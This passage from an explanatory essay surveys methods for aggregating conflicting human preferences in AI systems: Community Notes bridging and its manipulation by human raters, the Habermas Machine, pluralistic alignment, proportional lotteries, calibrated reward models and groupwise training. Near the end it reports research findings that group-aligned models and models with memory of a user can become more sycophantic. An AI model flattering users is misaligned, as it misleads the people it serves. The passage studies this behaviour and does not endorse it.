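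Coverage is still poor on some important topics. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), the monitoring company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the 2026 midterm elections. Meta uses a similar system, and *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

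### Accurate notes that stay hidden

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that X never showed the notes on 74% of misleading posts that had accurate ones. An accurate note can stay hidden because too few people rate it or because raters from different camps disagree about it.

More raters would ease the shortage of ratings. A note effectively needs ten ratings to appear, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer. Truong and colleagues ran the algorithm on simulated raters whose true views they knew. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it hid more than 40%, even though every rater was honest. The two simulations differed in other ways, but missing ratings are probably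 the main reason it hid more helpful notes.

More raters would not help with disagreement between the camps. If a note correctly says that a politician's claim is false, but the politician's supporters all rate it unhelpful, the note's intercept will stay below 0.40 however many people rate it. The simulation by Truong and colleagues doesn't count this as an error, because it defines a helpful note by the same kind of score that the algorithm estimates. So even its 1.3% figure leaves out accurate notes that one camp rejects.

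Wojcik and colleagues accepted that the rule would hide some good notes, because they thought showing a bad one would do more harm. That makes sense for a platform that needs both sides to trust it. But corrections may matter most on divisive subjects, where the rule gives each side something close to a veto.

### Coordinated voting

Bridging is harder to manipulate than a majority vote, because a thousand votes from one camp achieve little. But the algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, which can be insincere. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, studied what a group could do with accounts that appeared to hold different views. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a score below the median, fewer than ten coordinated ratings per note could have pushed up to 10.7% over the threshold. They also prove that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally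 raise a note's score by changing how much of its support the model attributes to viewpoint.

The study covers only the core scoring model. X has other defences, such as detecting groups of accounts that rate the same notes, and the team has added new ones in response to these results.

Hiding a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm broke down completely when about 12% of raters marked down every note they thought deserved to appear, even without coordinating. The filter for unreliable raters caught most of them until they reached that level, when they shifted the consensus it uses to judge raters and it stopped working. Real groups do try to influence the system. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to an investigation of a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes.

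### The Habermas Machine

Bridging can only choose among notes that somebody has written. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, writes new statements that a group might agree on. It uses two language models:

1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. One model drafts several group statements based on the opinions.
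3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, using that person's written opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head majorities, to choose the best drafts.
5. Participants rank these themselves and criticise the winner. The machine then writes revised statements, and the group votes again.

Predicting the rankings lets the system compare many drafts without asking people to read them all. But the Schulze method doesn't protect minorities, so any protection has to come from the drafting and the critiques. If three people in a group of five have the same favourite draft, that draft wins every head-to-head contest, whatever the other two think.

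The research involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and the revised statements incorporated both majority and dissenting views. The AI's lead is modest, but it is much easier to scale than human mediation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that it could in principle mediate among very large groups. *Habermolt* (2026) describes human attention as the limit, because participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops.

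Critics have focused on the goal more than the results. Volpe pointed out in 2025 that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, did not think deliberation should be designed to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández argued the same year that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that participants never talk to each other directly. They may therefore endorse the same statement without understanding why the others disagreed.

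## Different answers for different people

All the rules described so far produce one answer, or one lottery over answers, for the whole population. A public note on a post has to work that way, but a chatbot answers each user separately. Brodkey and colleagues give an example in which a shared answer lowers average utility. Half of a population gets a utility of 1 from response X and 0 from response Y, and the other half gets the reverse. Any single answer, or any random choice between the two, gives an average utility of 0.5. Giving each half the response it prefers raises the average to 1.

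In the earlier Pell Grant example, telling everyone about the grant gives an average gain of 3.2 points. Telling only the 20% of users who each gain 20 points raises the average to 4 and leaves nobody worse off, but the chatbot has to know who those users are.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways a model can reflect different views. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to bring up politics at a family dinner, and 60% of the population would say yes and 40% would say no.

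- *Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers, so every user reads the case for and the case against. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- *Steerable pluralism* means adapting the answer to a particular value, perspective or group. The chatbot might tell someone who values frankness to go ahead, and someone who values harmony to talk about something else.
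- *Distributional pluralism* means matching the population's spread of answers. The chatbot advises it in 60% of its replies and advises against it in the other 40%, whoever is asking.

Only steerable pluralism captures the gain in the opening example. A distributional model would give each person their favourite half the time, for an average utility of 0.5 again. In the 60/40 case, if people want the advice they would give themselves, always following the majority satisfies 60% of them. Answering at random in proportion to support satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Distributional pluralism makes more sense for simulating a survey, which is one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues suggest.

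Overton pluralism needs long answers, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. If the range of views is too wide, the model creates a false balance between strong and weak positions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that this was difficult for language models in 2024.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that developers should say whose judgements define success, whether those of the whole population, a country or a smaller group. It also identifies an opportunity for systems that present the range of views within a particular group, which could help to avoid treating its members as if they all agreed.

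### Answers in proportion to support

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the probability of each response to match the share of people who rank it first. A random dictatorship does this exactly, but it requires knowing people's favourites, and comparisons don't always reveal them. Consider two populations, each split into equal halves:

| | Ranking of one half | Ranking of the other half | Ranked first by |
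|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% |
| Population 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | A 0%, B 50%, C 50% |

Every comparison splits 50 to 50 in both populations, so no number of anonymous comparisons can tell them apart.

Comparisons do set an upper limit on the share of people who rank a response first, though. Everyone who ranks A first votes for A in every contest, so their share can't exceed A's lowest vote share. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit for each response and choose each response with probability proportional to its limit. In the earlier electorate, where 60% rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. The method chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, in proportion to first choices. Borda and maximal lotteries each always choose a single response here.

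In the two populations in the table, all three limits are 50%, so each response gets a probability of one third. A response that half the population ranks first therefore gets two thirds of its due share, while one that nobody ranks first also gets a probability of one third. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its due share, which is two thirds for three responses and a fifth for ten.

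Proportional answers also conflict with majority rule, because a response that beats all the others no longer wins every time. The method has a setting that shifts probability towards responses with broad support. Kim and colleagues tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films.

| Method | Wins against a randomly chosen film | Lowest fraction of its due share that any film received |
|---|---|---|
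| Proportional | 60% | 0.49 |
| Proportional, with the strongest shift | 78% | 0 |
| RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |

The proportional version also limits manipulation. Whatever its members report, a group that makes up a share w of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + w)/2. This guarantee is weak, since a group of 10% could in theory reach 55%, but Borda and maximal lotteries don't provide even that. In the film test, a group that misreported its preferences gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. The gain was less than 0.1 under the proportional method with a mild shift towards broad support.

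Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on responses in different styles. Compared with direct preference optimisation, the proportional method raised the lowest fraction from 0.38 to 0.50 and lowered the model's win rate against the original only from 84.8% to 84.0%. But GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the responses, so this test doesn't show how real people would react.

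### A few reward models that disagree as people do

Another approach keeps several reward models instead of one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a weighted set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer one response equals the share of people who prefer it. Two models are enough for the 60/40 electorate. One ranks the responses A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4.

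The set can be small even when the population is huge. If each of k models copied the preferences of a randomly chosen person, the expected squared error on a comparison that splits p to 1 − p would be p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). Twenty-five models would therefore give a typical error of 10 percentage points or less. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound of this form. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so they instead train one model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, adjust the weights, and repeat.

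They tried this with up to eight models on four datasets that had several ratings per comparison. As a baseline, they calculated the lowest error a single model could have if it always picked one side. If 70% of people prefer X, such a model in effect predicts 100%, so its squared error is 0.09. Sets of two to four models beat this baseline on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six.

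The baseline is a bit unfair to single models, since a Bradley–Terry model could predict 70% for that pair too. But a chatbot trained on one set of scores will still tend to give the higher-scoring response. With several reward models, a developer can train several chatbots and show all their answers, let each user pick a favourite, or choose one at random.

This method doesn't require data on who gave which rating or which groups raters belong to. But the models may represent viewpoints nobody holds. For example, a set of models with the rankings of Population 1 would be perfectly calibrated for Population 2, because every comparison is a tie in both populations.

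### Policies that depend on the user's groups

Chatbots with user accounts often have information about their users from settings, instructions and earlier conversations. If every user belonged to exactly one group, a developer could calculate a separate maximal lottery for each group. But a parent who works from home belongs to two groups and still gets one answer. Treating each combination of characteristics as its own group would leave some groups with very few raters, since five yes-or-no characteristics can combine in 32 ways.

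In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues introduced Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which handles overlapping groups with a single comparison per rater:

1. Keep a lottery over the responses, and a weight, for each group.
2. When a rater arrives, mix the lotteries of all the groups that the rater belongs to, according to their weights.
3. Draw one response from this mixture and another at random from the rest, and ask the rater to choose.
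4. In each of the rater's groups, shift the lottery towards responses that did well against the mixture, and raise the group's weight if its lottery did better than the mixture.
5. After the last rater, average the policies from all the rounds.

With enough data, no fixed lottery would win noticeably more votes than this policy in any group. The distortion limit for maximal lotteries then applies to every group. With β = 5, for example, each group gets at least about 40% of the average utility that its own best fixed lottery would provide. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

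To test the method on human ratings, Brodkey and colleagues used the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees. They set some people aside to help choose the groups, which left 3,369. One of the six overlapping groups was everyone, and the other five were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The researchers simulated one comparison per person, assuming that people always choose the coffee they rated higher. They measured welfare with the ratings of people they had left out of training. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

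| Policy | Coffee | AI-rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Single maximal lottery | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Using groups raised the worst group's welfare from roughly 78% of its benchmark to 93%. But handing out coffees at random achieved about 89%, so most of the improvement over the maximal lottery required no learning. The policies trained for the whole population had raised average welfare but lowered the welfare of several groups.

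The last column comes from a second study, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played different personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Two of the explanations were wrong, which is partly why choosing at random did so badly.

The coffee result probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at some of the data and deliberately included groups with unusual preferences. The assumption that raters are perfectly consistent mattered less. When simulated raters sometimes chose the coffee they liked less (β = 4), the worst group's distortion was still 1.09 with groups, compared with 1.27 for the maximal lottery.

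### How many raters a small group needs

Giving groups separate answers reduces the loss from making everyone share one, but it increases sampling error because each answer is estimated from fewer raters. In the theory behind GLHF, the error for a group falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of raters from that group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, 1,000 randomly chosen raters will include only about 50 of its members. To estimate the group's preferences as precisely as the whole population's, the developer would need 1,000 raters from the group, or about 20,000 in total.

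Adding more groups does little by itself to increase the error, which depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm. The smallest group therefore largely determines how many raters the project needs. A developer can save money by recruiting extra people from small groups, as long as it doesn't overweight them in estimates for the whole population.

Regularised averaging can also help, using the population's answers as the prior for each group. Suppose 60% of the population would say yes, and the groups' shares typically differ from that by 10 percentage points. Then τ² is 0.01 and s² is about 0.23, so for a group with 50 raters the best γ is 0.23/(0.23 + 50 × 0.01), or 0.32. The typical error falls from 6.8 percentage points to 5.6. But this pulls every small group's estimate towards the majority, which understates how much an unusual group differs.

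### What large, diverse datasets show

PRISM is the best-known dataset on disagreement about chatbots. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects. At the start of a conversation, people rated responses from up to four models. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting the top rating, compared with the 25% expected from picking one of four at random.

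Some of that variation comes from people asking different questions. But Kirk and colleagues also found different preferences among people who asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

They then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. A panel of 100 white Americans seemed to do slightly better for the US population on average than a representative panel of 100, but it left non-white people worse off.

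A less obvious limitation of PRISM is that its models tended to give similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. People chose between responses that expressed different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

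This matters for collecting feedback, because raters can't choose a response that no model has written. Only 15% of sets of four responses generated in the usual way included one that expressed traditional values. Adding raters would not reveal a preference for such responses when none is offered.

Zhang and colleagues got more varied responses by asking one model to write four at once, representing diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%. They then tried to train models to favour particular values, using PRISM's prompts. With PRISM's original responses, the fine-tuned models beat the untrained ones only about half the time. With the more varied responses, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these preferences, but not that people who hold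 them were happier with the answers.

Zhang and colleagues also released the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so it is better suited than PRISM to estimating how opinion divides on a given prompt.

Training a model for a particular group seems to teach it that group's opinions. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, used Pew survey answers to train four small language models for each of 13 American demographic groups. On questions where the groups' most common answers differ, models gave their own group's most common answer 29% of the time before direct preference optimisation and 41% after. Models trained for other groups gave that answer only 28% of the time.

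Every group gained, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened when people were grouped by politics, gender or marital status, and probably by education or income too. Training on a group's most common answer also ignores minorities within the group, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

Adjusting for individuals could avoid this, but it's hard to do well. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimated how each of 1,394 PRISM raters uses the rating scale, and pulled the estimates towards the average rater's. These regularised estimates cut the error in predicting people's ratings by 8.6%, compared with 7.0% for unregularised ones. But accuracy in predicting which of two responses someone prefers stayed at 68%, because the method corrects for how people use the scale, not for what they like.

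Reward models also struggle to judge personalised answers. According to *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), their scores correlate with human ratings at only about 0.3, and even trained raters agree with each other only moderately. Larger models don't necessarily do better. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the 20-billion-parameter version of the InternLM2 reward model scored below the 7-billion-parameter version. Claims that personalisation works therefore need checking with the people who receive the answers.

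### Objections to separate answers

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. X can't show a note to half of its users and still call it a shared verdict, and a city can't have a different speed limit for each driver. Even a private answer can affect other people, for instance if it encourages someone to harass a neighbour. Separate answers are meant for matters that mainly concern the person asking, such as tone, level of detail and which grants to mention. That allows a lot of personalisation, but people still need a common rule for deciding which matters are private.

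Designers also choose the groups. GLHF protects only the groups on its list, so a policy could serve both parents and students well on average while serving student parents badly. Adding student parents to the list is easy, but few raters may be student parents. Demographic categories can also miss much of the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues cite research in which people who matched on every recorded trait still disagreed sharply. Raj tested whether six characteristics, including age, education and politics, predicted how people use the rating scale. Only gender had a clear effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in raters' baseline scores.

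Calibrated reward models don't require anyone to name groups, but they can't identify which viewpoints people hold. Letting users choose from a few kinds of answer may be the best compromise, since the developer then doesn't have to guess users' views from their age or income. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad attributes risks stereotyping people.

A third worry is that personalised models will flatter people or divide them. The evidence on flattery is mixed. Zhao and colleagues tested whether training for a group makes a model more sycophantic, such as by making it more willing to abandon a correct answer when a user doubts it. Sycophancy rose or fell depending on the group and the measure, with little change on average. But the test questions contained no clues about who was asking, so the results don't show how a model treats a user whose opinions it knows. Zhao and colleagues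 cite other research in which a model's memory of its user made sycophancy worse.

Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of reward models partly because they think extreme personalisation could create echo chambers. They didn't test this, and a small set might not help much, since two chatbots, one for each political camp, would still let people hear only their own side. A more promising safeguard is to personalise tone and detail but present the range of reasonable views on contested questions.

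Finally, a model that gives answers in proportion to their support can give harmful ones. If 3% of a population would tell a friend to stop taking a prescribed medicine, a distributional model would give that advice 30,000 times in a million replies. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers. Halpern and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated set of reward models can drop those that disagree with the population unusually often without losing much calibration. But this filters out unpopular views rather than harmful ones, so it could drop a harmless minority taste and keep a dangerous belief that 40% of people share. Developers therefore still have to decide separately which answers are off-limits, and apply the same limits to every user.
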